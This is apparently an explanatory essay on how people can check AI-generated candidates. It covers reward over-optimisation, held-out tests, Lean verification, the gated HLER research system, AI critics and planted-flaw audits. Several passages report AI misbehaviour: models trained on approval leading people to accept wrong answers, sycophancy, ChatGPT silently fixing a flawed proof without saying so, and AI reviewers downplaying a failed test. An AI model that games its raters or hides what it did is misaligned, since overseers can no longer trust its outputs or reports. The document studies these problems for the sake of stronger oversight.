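The hospital could ask a fresh panel to rate the winners, which would correct for luck but not for an impression that every reader shares. Of the two panels of nine compared earlier, one had erratic members and the other was misled by the candidates' descriptions. If the erratic panel chose the winner, a similar fresh panel would on average give it 69% of its original lead over the average candidate, and that whole 69% would reflect true merit. If the misled panel chose the winner, a fresh panel with the same weakness would give it 97% of its original lead, although only 24% of the original lead reflects true merit.

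The people who judged Wen and colleagues' question-answering models had not supplied the ratings used in training, but they still approved more wrong answers after training. When Yang and Shi had a second AI judge rate the optimised system's hypotheses, it scored them lower for quality than ordinary hypotheses but higher for novelty. Its overall scores did not fall, so a new judge would have only partly revealed the problem.

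Developers can also keep some criteria out of training and use them only for checking. The hospital might reserve its rule about staff who are already worried. A similar test for flattery would probably have warned OpenAI. But a reserved criterion loses its value if developers keep retraining until the generator passes, because they are then training on it indirectly.

Developers can also limit how far they optimise. In the hospital example, the list is best after two rounds but approval keeps rising, so the hospital would need to test some candidates after each round to know when to stop. The formula from Aouad and colleagues can't give the number of rounds, because the hospital doesn't know the values to put into it. Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from increasing, which works only for a fault that someone has already identified.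 Research cited by Aouad and colleagues found that averaging several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

Rating results instead of proposals addresses the cause more directly. In Si and colleagues' study, the AI ideas' apparent advantage disappeared when the ideas were tried out. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, correctness improved and people approved wrong outputs far less often than after training on approval. Yang and Shi's most successful system also came from an optimiser that gave credit only for true hypotheses, although its score used the faulty rule for surprise. The system drafted 30 hypotheses and selected 10 in a separate step. Of those 10, 83% were true, compared with 79% when the same model proposed only ten, and more of the true ones were unexpected. Yang and Shi confirmed this for only one model on one table, and much of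 the benefit came from a few recurring hypotheses.

Results can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. A generator rewarded for accuracy on old records would learn to propose more indicators like the lactate indicator. To avoid this, the hospital would have to reward only correct alarms that came before any staff member had recorded a concern.

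## What should reviewers do besides rate?

Reviewers should also be able to propose candidates, change the ones they receive, decide in advance which tests a candidate must pass, and stop the process. Each of these takes more work than filling in a rating form. Tests that don't depend on opinion offer the strongest protection. The evidence for requiring human approval at set points is weaker than the headline results suggest. AI critics can supply objections, but someone still has to check them.

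### Proposing candidates first

Before its nine clinicians open the generator's list, the hospital could ask them to write down the warning signs they would expect. Suppose they name 30, and 24 of those are also among the generator's 200. The other six are possible gaps in the generator's list. The overlap is also a rough sign that the generator covers four-fifths of what experienced staff would think of, though comparing the lists can't show what both have missed. If each clinician spent an hour on this, it would take nine hours in total, compared with more than 200 for rating the whole list.

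The order matters because people who start from a finished list tend to work within it, as the policy experts who began with GPT-4's topics mostly did. Gu and Wang (2026), in *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, report something similar with a list that no AI had written. They collected 26 indicators for judging health chatbots from the patient's side, using published articles and discussions with four experts. At that early stage, they replaced "empathy", one of the five headings in a standard framework, with the broader heading "human-likeness", based on the articles and the experts' views.

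Twenty other experts then rated the 26 indicators. The form had blank fields for additions, deletions and changes, and the panel met online between rounds, partly to look for missing indicators. The panel removed five indicators in the first round and merged eight into four at the meeting, which left 17, with no net additions. Perhaps nothing was missing, since the list came from a systematic search, or the list may have narrowed the experts' thinking. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no second panel that started without a list.

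A reviewer can also ask the generator to try again. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system called Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research, in which AI agents propose questions about a dataset, analyse it and write a paper. A researcher who likes none of the questions can change the constraints and ask for more. The generator produced a much higher share of feasible questions when it was given details of the data. With an inventory of the dataset's variables and a profile of their gaps and patterns, 69 of its 79 questions were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 when it had only the dataset's name and a broad description.

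The hospital could similarly tell its generator when staff record concerns about patients, and rule out measures that depend on which tests doctors choose to order. But someone would already have to suspect what is wrong with the lactate indicator.

### Editing and merging

If two of the hospital's candidate indicators measure nearly the same thing, a panel that only rates will probably pass both, and anyone who later adds up the indicators will count that thing twice. Gu and Wang's panel could merge overlapping indicators.

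Their panel also treated disagreement as a reason to reconsider an indicator. To stay on the list unchanged, an indicator needed an average importance rating of at least 7 out of 10, full marks from more than 20% of the experts, and a standard deviation below a quarter of its average. The panel could revise an indicator that fell short instead of dropping it. In the earlier example, the lactate indicator's ratings ran from 2 to 9, with a standard deviation of about half the average, so this rule would have sent it to discussion. A clinician who knew why doctors order the test could then have suggested using only results from lactate tests given to every patient on a fixed schedule. That would measure the patients' condition instead of the doctors' worry, although the ward might have to start doing such tests.

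Ratings of a candidate no longer apply once it is edited, so Gu and Wang had all 20 experts rate the merged indicators. Merging can also hide a flaw. If the clinicians combined the number of lactate tests with the measured lactate level, the result might pass later checks because one half is sound, even though the other is flawed. Editing doesn't guarantee improvement, either. Gu and Wang have not yet tried the index with chatbot users, so nobody knows whether the 17 indicators measure quality better than the original 26.

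Sometimes the right edit is to claim less. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a larger study of HLER, describes an AI-written paper on whether a health insurance scheme led older people in China to use more outpatient care. People tended to join the scheme around retirement, and poor health affects when people retire, so those who joined might have needed more care anyway. Early drafts presented the insurance as the cause of the increase, but after several rounds of review, the final version reported only an association. Likewise, the hospital could stop using the lactate count as an early warning and keep it as a sign that staff are worried, which might help with planning.

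### Setting the tests in advance

Once reviewers have seen a promising result, they can usually find a reason to accept it. This is harder if they have already written down what a candidate must achieve, on which patients, and compared with what.

One such test is prediction on held-out data. The hospital withholds last year's records from the generator, lets it search the older ones, and checks whether each candidate predicts which patients get worse in the withheld records. A pattern that arose by chance in the older records will usually not appear in the newer ones. Most of the experts who reviewed reports from the biomarker system CoDaS wanted checks like this.

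With 200 candidates, some will pass by luck. If the 40 flawed ones were worthless and each had a 5% chance of passing, about two would get through. The hospital could divide the 5% threshold by 200. This much stricter test would keep the chance of even one lucky pass below 5%, but it would also reject more sound candidates. Zhu and Wang warn that a researcher using HLER could similarly try dozens of machine-generated questions and report only the one with a significant result. The system logs the questions it didn't pursue, so others can count them, but it doesn't correct for them. Like criteria kept out of training, the held-out records also lose their value if people keep adjusting candidates until they pass.

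The lactate indicator would pass a held-out test easily, because doctors order lactate tests for the same reasons every year. To expose it, the hospital has to compare it with a simple baseline, which here is what the staff already know. Suppose the records cover 10,000 patient-nights:

| Group | Patient-nights | Patient got worse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Lactate alarm | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
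| Lactate alarm, concern already recorded | 900 | 298 | 33% |
| Lactate alarm, no concern recorded | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| No concern recorded, with or without an alarm | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |

In the second row, patients with an alarm are six times as likely to get worse as the average patient, but nine in ten of those alarms concern patients someone was already worried about. Among patients nobody was worried about, those with an alarm are no more likely to get worse than those without one. The lactate count would therefore fail a rule that an indicator must beat the last row, even if all nine clinicians had rated it 9.

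This test needs an analyst who can find the time of the first recorded concern for every patient. It also depends on staff writing their concerns down. If they often worry without recording it, some lactate alarms will seem early when they are not.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can apply a stricter test by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If the code runs without errors or unproved gaps, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, even if a reader finds the proof unconvincing.

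On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. For an earlier, much smaller release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

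The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 in the collection, but the true share with errors could be much higher because few people had had time to read them. A mathematician who needed a week for each manuscript would take about 14 years to read them all.

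Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them, Infobae reports. A panel that rated the manuscripts by reading them might well reject a correct proof because it is badly written or approve a wrong one because it reads well, whereas a check in Lean doesn't depend on the prose.

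Lean can accept a formal version of a proof even when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a version of ChatGPT a true statement with a wrong proof and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct one, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that the Lean code had passed might conclude that the written proof was right.

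They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, where a derivative measures how fast something changes. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code establishes the theorem but doesn't guarantee that the argument in the paper is correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

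So a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they care about, and read the written argument if they want to rely on it. This is much less work than checking every step, but it takes expertise.

Formal checks are more useful for models than for hospital indicators, because whether an indicator works depends on what happens to patients and can't be formally proved. For the mixing tank described earlier, a solver could search for flow rates that satisfy every constraint, and might prove that none exist. That would rule out the model as contradictory, however the specialists had voted. But the solver would not detect a safety limit that the generator had left out.

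### Stopping the process

A panel that can reject candidates only one at a time has no good way to handle a list that is bad throughout. The hospital could instead test 20 candidates chosen at random and return the whole list if more than two fail. If the tests reveal every flaw, the hospital would return a list with 40 flawed candidates about 81% of the time and one with 10 about 7% of the time. This would save the clinicians many hours of rating, though the hospital would sometimes return a fairly good list.

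Reviewers also need the authority to act on their doubts. The expert testers who felt something was off about the GPT-4o update could not block it, and OpenAI released it.

Holding back a result also has drawbacks. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical basis of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it, Hindustan Times reports. If the proof is wrong, the physicists may save others a lot of wasted effort. But until they release it, no one else can look for errors, and five people will check it much more slowly than a whole field would.

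### The HLER experiment

Zhu, Wang and Zhang ran the largest test described here of giving reviewers the power to stop work along with other powers. HLER now had three gates where a person had to approve the work before it could continue: the choice of question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and publication. Fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, while a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed questions, criticised methods and wrote the paper.

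In the comparison system, the same model did the same reasoning tasks with the same prompts, but it also wrote its own code for the data and statistics, and no gate could stop it. Each system attempted a study 25 times on each of four datasets (UK Biobank, two large Chinese surveys, and population registers from the Qing dynasty), which gives 200 runs. Another 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately. Three experts judged every run by majority vote.

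| Per 100 runs | With HLER | Without gates or fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Question not feasible with the data | 17 | 63 |
| Claim about causes not credible | 35 | 69 |
| Report inconsistent with its results or sources | 22 | 71 |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16 | 72 |

The last row is the headline result, a fall from 72% to 16%. The 16% is lower than every other number in its column, even though any one of those defects should count as critical. It is that low because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when someone at a gate noticed a serious flaw and withheld approval. They reasoned that HLER had contained the failure.

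At least 19 runs therefore made claims that the experts did not find credible but were not counted as failures. HLER produced at most 65 sound studies per 100. It could have produced as few as 26 if no run had more than one kind of defect, while the other system produced 28. In that other system, the defects nearly always occurred together, so HLER's true figure is probably much closer to 65 than to 26. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs the gates stopped.

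This scoring makes sense if the aim is to stop bad work from being published. A hospital that wants to keep flawed indicators off its wards should look at the 16 and the 72. If it instead wants to know how many usable indicators it will get, it should compare 28 with a number no higher than 65. The failure rate is not enough on its own, because a review that rejected everything would have a rate of zero.

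The scoring also weakens the comparison between the systems, since only HLER had gates and could earn this credit. The experts were not told which system had produced a run, but they could have worked it out when the record ended with a refusal to publish.

Zhu and colleagues expected HLER to help most with data that the language model knew least about. Failures fell most on the Qing registers, from 22 of 25 runs without HLER to 4 of 25 with it. PubMed, a database of medical research, had two results for that dataset and 18,601 for UK Biobank. But 16 of 25 runs on UK Biobank also failed without HLER, and the difference between 22 and 16 could easily be due to chance. PubMed counts are also a poor guide to how well a model knows a historical dataset, as the researchers acknowledge.

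### Was it the gates or the code?

The 80 additional runs used the two Chinese surveys. Each combination had 20 runs, and the table gives the number that failed:

| | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Averaged over both rows, the gates reduced failures from 53% to 33%, and fixed code reduced them from 58% to 28%. Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, gives a p-value of roughly 0.11 for the gates and 0.01 for the code. The evidence for fixed code is stronger, even though the paper's subtitle credits human oversight. Part of the gates' effect comes from counting withheld studies as successes.

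Zhu and colleagues suggest that gates and fixed code may work better together. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, 10 more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone (15 and 25). That difference amounts to two runs out of 20, so they are right to call the result exploratory.

It isn't clear how the fixed code helped. Errors in handling data were the main fault in only one of the 72 failed runs without HLER and one of the 16 with it. Such errors may have been more common, since the experts recorded only the most serious fault in each run. Or the fixed code may have helped by giving the model stable results to write about, so that its text matched its numbers more often.

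### Who was at the gates?

The paper says that a human principal investigator, the researcher in charge of a study, controlled the three gates. But its methods section mentions "gate-specific approval agents" and "gate prompts", which were active only in HLER. An approval agent sounds like a language model. It may have prepared a summary for the investigator or made some of the decisions itself.

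If people made every decision, they made up to 420, with at most three in each of 140 runs. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many investigators there were, and they state that they did not measure how long investigators spent at a gate, what they looked at or whether two of them would have agreed. The reported cost of $0.80 to $1.50 per run covers the use of the model but not people's time. A hospital therefore can't learn from the study how many hours a gate needs, or whether its clinicians would start approving things automatically after dozens of decisions.

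In one reported case, a person did stop a study. The AI agents proposed to measure whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. That comparison works only if inflammation was changing in the same way in both groups beforehand. A test in the fixed code showed that it was not (p < 0.001). The AI reviewers played down this result in early drafts and suggested that a smaller sample might fix the problem. After further rounds of review, they treated it as a reason not to publish, and the investigator stopped the study at the last gate.

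Here the statistical test revealed the flaw, and the investigator had the power to act on it. Without the test, the investigator could have acted on the flaw only after noticing it in a well-written draft. The hospital's clinicians are in that position when they read the description of the lactate indicator.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in a candidate and reports them to the reviewer. It can help because checking an objection is often easier than thinking of one. A clinician who would never have asked why staff order lactate tests can understand the question at once when someone raises it.

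In the Navier–Stokes study, Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which step of the paper worried them and asked for any mismatch with the Lean code. In under four minutes, it reported that the paper needed four derivatives and the code five, and gave page and line numbers so that the researchers could check this in both documents. The same version of ChatGPT had repaired the faulty polynomial proof without saying so when they asked only for a translation. The hospital should therefore ask its critic directly for faults, because a critic asked only to summarise or improve a candidate might hide them. The researchers had also chosen the right step to ask about, which a less expert user might not have done.

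Critics also raise faulty objections. On the *Nature* papers, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms held up. If the hospital's critic did as well and made five objections to each candidate, the clinicians would have 1,000 objections to consider, 400 of them faulty in some way. Spending a minute on each of the 1,000 would add almost 17 hours to each clinician's work. A critic that reported only its most serious objection to each candidate would save most of that time, but it might choose the wrong one.

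The HLER experiment suggests that critics are not enough unless someone can act on what they find. Both systems used AI agents with identical prompts to criticise the method and review the paper, yet 72% of runs failed in the system without gates or fixed code. The critics may have prevented other failures, but the experiment couldn't measure this because every run included them.

A critic's approval is even less informative when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. In the first HLER study, the AI reviewer's average score for a paper rose from 4.8 out of 10 for the first draft to 6.3 for the last. Scores for clarity rose by 2.1 points and scores for novelty by 0.3. The same language model wrote and reviewed the papers, and Zhu and Wang recognise that this makes the evaluation partly circular. The papers may have improved, or the model may have used each review to tailor them to what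 the reviewer scores highly.

### Debate, and deferring to the critic

A single critic argues only one side. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate made people more accurate, but they still chose the wrong side more than a third of the time.

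A debate about the lactate indicator might work well, because the system arguing against it would have an incentive to raise the question of who orders the tests. But if both debaters are copies of one model, and that model has never learned that ordering a test can reveal a doctor's suspicion, neither will mention it. Debaters also can't supply a fact that is only in the hospital's records, so persuasiveness alone may decide the debate.

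Reviewers may also start deferring to the critic instead of the generator. Nine independent clinicians as good as A would together miss only about 4 flawed candidates. If all nine followed a critic as good as A, they would miss 12, the same number A misses alone.

Reviewers may also wrongly take a critic's silence to mean that a candidate is safe. The hospital could reduce this risk by making the critic give its best objection to every candidate, including the good ones. Clinicians would then have to consider the objection itself, because every candidate would have one.

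## How can one find out whether a review catches errors?

The most direct way is to put known flaws in the queue and count how many the reviewers flag. Approval rates, review times and agreement between reviewers are easier to collect, but they can't prove that a review works, though they can sometimes prove that it is failing. European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch.

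### What the routine figures can rule out

Suppose the hospital's panel rejects 4 of the 200 candidates. It caught at most 4 of the 40 flawed ones, so at least 36 of the 196 it approved are flawed. The hospital doesn't know that 40 are flawed, but if it has good reason to think that at least a tenth of the generator's output is flawed, four rejections are far too few.

A high rejection rate is harder to interpret. If 40 of 200 candidates are flawed and a panel rejects 100, it may have caught all of the flawed ones or none. Rejecting 100 at random would catch about 20 flawed candidates and throw out about 80 sound ones.

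The rate at which reviewers agree with the machine has a similar weakness. An outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites this figure as raising doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgment. But if Viogén was right in 95% of cases, officers with perfect judgment would also have agreed with it 95% of the time. If it was right in only 80%, the officers accepted a wrong recommendation in at least 15% of cases. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the system was wrong and whether the officers disagreed with it in those cases. Agreement among reviewers is even weaker evidence that a review catches errors, because people misled by the same description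 tend to agree closely.

Review times can show that a reviewer skipped the check. If a description takes a minute to read and a clinician rates it after five seconds, the clinician didn't read it. But a longer review isn't necessarily better. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who received an AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation took 48.5 seconds. The two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

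The recommendations did change people's mistakes, though. People who saw the recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people who worked without AI, a change that accuracy alone would not have shown. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they needed as much evidence as those who knew less.

In other cases, a faster review is worse. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short business briefs against company filings. When Lijo gave it an error rate for the AI drafter that was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Judged by time alone, the less careful review would have looked like an improvement. The reviewer was a language model, so this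 isn't direct evidence about people.

### Planting flaws

The hospital can investigate the candidates that its clinicians flag, but it has no list of the flaws they missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes how researchers handled this problem when testing an AI system that looks for mistakes in scientific papers. People could check which of the 316 possible mistakes it reported were real, but they couldn't tell how many others it had overlooked. The researchers therefore inserted 90 mistakes into 15 copies of papers and measured how many of those the system found.

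The hospital could seed its queue with flaws in five steps:

1. Someone outside the panel takes candidates that the hospital has already tested and found sound, and spoils each one with a single change.
2. Other experts confirm that each change creates a real flaw and that a reviewer could notice it.
3. The hospital hides the altered candidates at random places in the queue, in the usual format. It also adds some unaltered candidates that it knows are sound.
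4. It counts how many planted flaws and how many known sound candidates each clinician flags.
5. It removes every plant before anyone uses the approved list or trains the generator on the ratings.

A small edit may be enough to plant a convincing error in a sound indicator. Suppose the indicator uses the rise in breathing rate between midnight and 4 a.m. to predict which patients will get worse after 4 a.m. Changing "after 4 a.m." to "after 2 a.m." makes the indicator flawed, because some of the readings then come from patients who have already got worse.

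Leaving something out can also create a flaw. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. One error was the deletion of a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A careful reviewer should notice such a gap, even though it leaves no false statement to find.

That test did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have earned a perfect score. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed four versions of each paper, one clean and three with planted errors. The altered versions usually had only four errors each, because most real papers aren't full of mistakes. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, so the researchers could see which kinds a system missed.

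The hospital should also vary the kinds of errors it plants. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught far more slips than conceptual errors. If most of the planted errors were wrong digits, the hospital would learn little from a high catch rate about how well the panel catches conceptual errors like the one in the lactate indicator.

### Checking that the plants are really flawed

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed procedure for confirming planted flaws. The researchers built 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments to test AI judges. One proposal in each pair described a published experiment, and the other was the same except for a flaw that a language model had added. The typical edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words. Automated checks then tested whether the edit really changed the experiment, whether a reader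 could detect the flaw from the text alone, and whether odd wording gave it away.

People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs in two stages. First, they saw both proposals in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one without knowing which was the original. Then they learned which flaw was intended and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 of the 210 pairs they reviewed. The sample had a larger share of difficult pairs than the full set. After adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the full set was valid (95% interval 81% to 91%). Only one person checked each pair, so a second opinion might have changed some verdicts.

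In most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the experiment had changed but not that it was clearly worse. If the hospital's planted flaws were no more reliable, about three in 20 would not be clear flaws. A clinician with perfect judgment might approve those three and appear to have missed them.

Doubtful plants were also more common among those that looked hard. Checkers rejected 34% of the 79 pairs on which all three leading AI models had failed, compared with 7% of the 88 pairs that at least two models had solved. So the hospital shouldn't wait for the results and then recheck only the plants its clinicians missed. That would remove bad plants that counted against the clinicians but keep bad plants they had flagged, which would inflate the catch rate.

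Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested in *EduPanel* whether people catch planted errors. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten qualities, first alone and then after seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had raised or lowered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. Eight of the planted errors failed screening. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's accurate scores. By the formulas used earlier, their sensitivity was 1.13 and their threshold 0.72.

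When screening errors, Dong and colleagues dropped those that people could identify only with knowledge from outside the video and those on which the experts had no clear consensus. These rules make the scoring fair, but if the hospital used them, both might exclude the lactate indicator. The people who write the planted errors may also share the panel's blind spots. A ward doctor who has never wondered why colleagues order lactate tests won't plant that flaw. The hospital could ask a records analyst to write some of the planted errors, or use indicators that failed when other hospitals tried them.

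### False threats at airports

Airports have long used seeded flaws. In threat image projection, a computer inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of some passengers' bags. Security officers find out whether they caught each one, and their employer records how often they catch them. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

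In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 images sampled from a European airport where officers caught 88% of the false threats. About 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because the threat was in an impossible position or lay where no terrorist would hide it. This was true of 65% of images in which the threat appeared among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those in which it was inside a bag.

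Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so the 88% likely overstates how well the officers would detect real ones. Officers might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. But Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who find more of the fake threats also do better on a separate certification test. A hospital could likewise trust planted flaws more for comparing clinicians than for estimating how many real flaws they catch.

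The hospital can test whether its plants are recognisable. After the review, it could tell the clinicians that the queue contained plants and ask them to pick out the plants from a mixture of plants and ordinary flawed candidates. If the clinicians did better than chance, something other than the flaws would be making the plants recognisable.

### Does planting flaws make reviewers more alert?

Planted flaws might improve a reviewer's performance as well as measure it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that detection drops when targets are rare, and planting flaws should offset some of that drop by making flaws more common. The earlier reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 caught only 11% of the flaws when 10 of 200 candidates were flawed. Adding 20 candidates with planted flaws raises the flawed share from 5% to about 14%. If the reviewer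 knows this and adjusts, the catch rate rises to about 32% for both real and planted flaws, but the reviewer would also wrongly flag four or five sound candidates instead of about one.

Real reviewers would probably adjust less than this. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that false threats and the feedback on them should help officers stay attentive, but their study measured realism, not alertness. The EDPS recommends similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee AI and gives threat image projection as its example. The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from this kind of review.

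Knowing that there is a flaw to find can help an AI judge. Ebadian and colleagues told AI models that one of the two proposals in each of 896 difficult pairs was flawed, and the models chose the sound proposal more often. If people respond the same way, a hospital that announces it is planting errors may get better reviews while it does so, but the catch rate it measures might not last after the planting stops.

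### Two reviewers compared

Seeded flaws and known sound candidates give the hospital the two rates it needs to estimate sensitivity and threshold. Suppose clinician D catches 70% of the planted flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound candidates. Clinician E catches 95% but wrongly flags 75%:

D: d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81, and c = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) = 0.38

E: d′ = 1.645 − 0.674 = 0.97, and c = −½ × (1.645 + 0.674) = −1.16

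On the hospital's list, E would catch 38 of the 40 flawed candidates but also reject 120 of the 160 sound ones. D would catch 28 and reject only 16 sound ones. By these figures, D is much better at telling flawed candidates from sound ones, although a manager who looked only at the catch rate would prefer E. E's higher catch rate comes mainly from rejecting more candidates overall.

However, d′ relies on the assumption that the bell curves for flawed and sound candidates are equally wide. If some flaws are obvious and others subtle, the curve for flawed candidates may be wider. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found signs of this at an airport. In one condition, they told officers to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among the officers who then objected more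 often, the catch rate for familiar threats rose from 79% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, but eye tracking found no significant change in how often they looked at the threats, so they seem to have become readier to object rather than worse at telling threats from harmless items.

An alternative measure allows the curves to have different widths:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

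Here s is the width of the curve for sound candidates divided by the width for flawed ones. If s is 1, dₐ is the same as d′. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating dₐ with s = 0.5 for this type of X-ray inspection, which changes the comparison between D and E:

| Clinician | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | dₐ with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 1.47 |
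| E | 95% | 75% | 0.97 | −1.16 | 1.65 |

E now appears slightly better. Sterchi and colleagues warn against using s = 0.5 for every task, and nobody has measured it for people who rate indicators. When two reviewers have such different thresholds, the hospital can't safely rank them from one pair of rates each.

The hospital can get more information from the 1-to-9 ratings it already collects. It could count every rating of 6 or lower as a flag, then every rating of 5 or lower, and so on. Each cut-off gives a new catch rate and false alarm rate, so the hospital can compare D and E at the same false alarm rate. Dong and colleagues used people's ratings in this way to plot catch rate against false alarm rate, and the area under the curve was 0.77. This means roughly that, given a randomly chosen planted error and a randomly chosen accurate score, the experts would object more strongly to the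 planted error 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

The hospital should also record what clinicians do after noticing a flaw. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats detecting problems as a signal detection task and separates it from intervention, which requires the power and resources to stop or change what the system does. A clinician who writes "odd timing" beside a planted item but still rates it 8 has noticed the flaw but hasn't kept the item off the list.

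### How many plants are enough?

Suppose a clinician catches 14 of 20 planted flaws. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but 20 plants leave a lot of uncertainty. A simple way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two catches and two misses, which gives 16 out of 24, or p = 0.667. The interval is then

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / 24]

The interval for the clinician's detection rate runs from about 48% to 86%, so the clinician may miss anywhere from about half of such flaws to one in seven. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side would take around 80 planted flaws, a lot to add to a list of 200.

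Strict minimum scores are therefore risky with so few planted errors. If the hospital retrained everyone who caught fewer than 12 of the 20, a clinician whose true catch rate was 70% would fail about one time in nine. Airports can judge their officers on far more false threats over a year.

The hospital could better estimate its nine clinicians' average catch rate by giving each of them different planted flaws. But if they all see the same 20, it can learn how many the panel misses by majority vote. If the clinicians each catch 70% and err independently, the panel should miss only about two of the 20. If it missed six, shared blind spots would be a likely explanation.

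Another option is to test some of the candidates that the panel approved. If a random sample of k candidates contains no flaws, Lijo notes that one can be 95% confident that the true share of flawed ones is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For 20 clean tests, this is about 14%. It would take 299 clean tests to show that no more than 1% of a continuing supply of approved candidates is flawed. Unlike checks with planted flaws, these tests measure the flaws the generator produces, including ones nobody thought to plant. But the hospital needs tests that can reveal those flaws.

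### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

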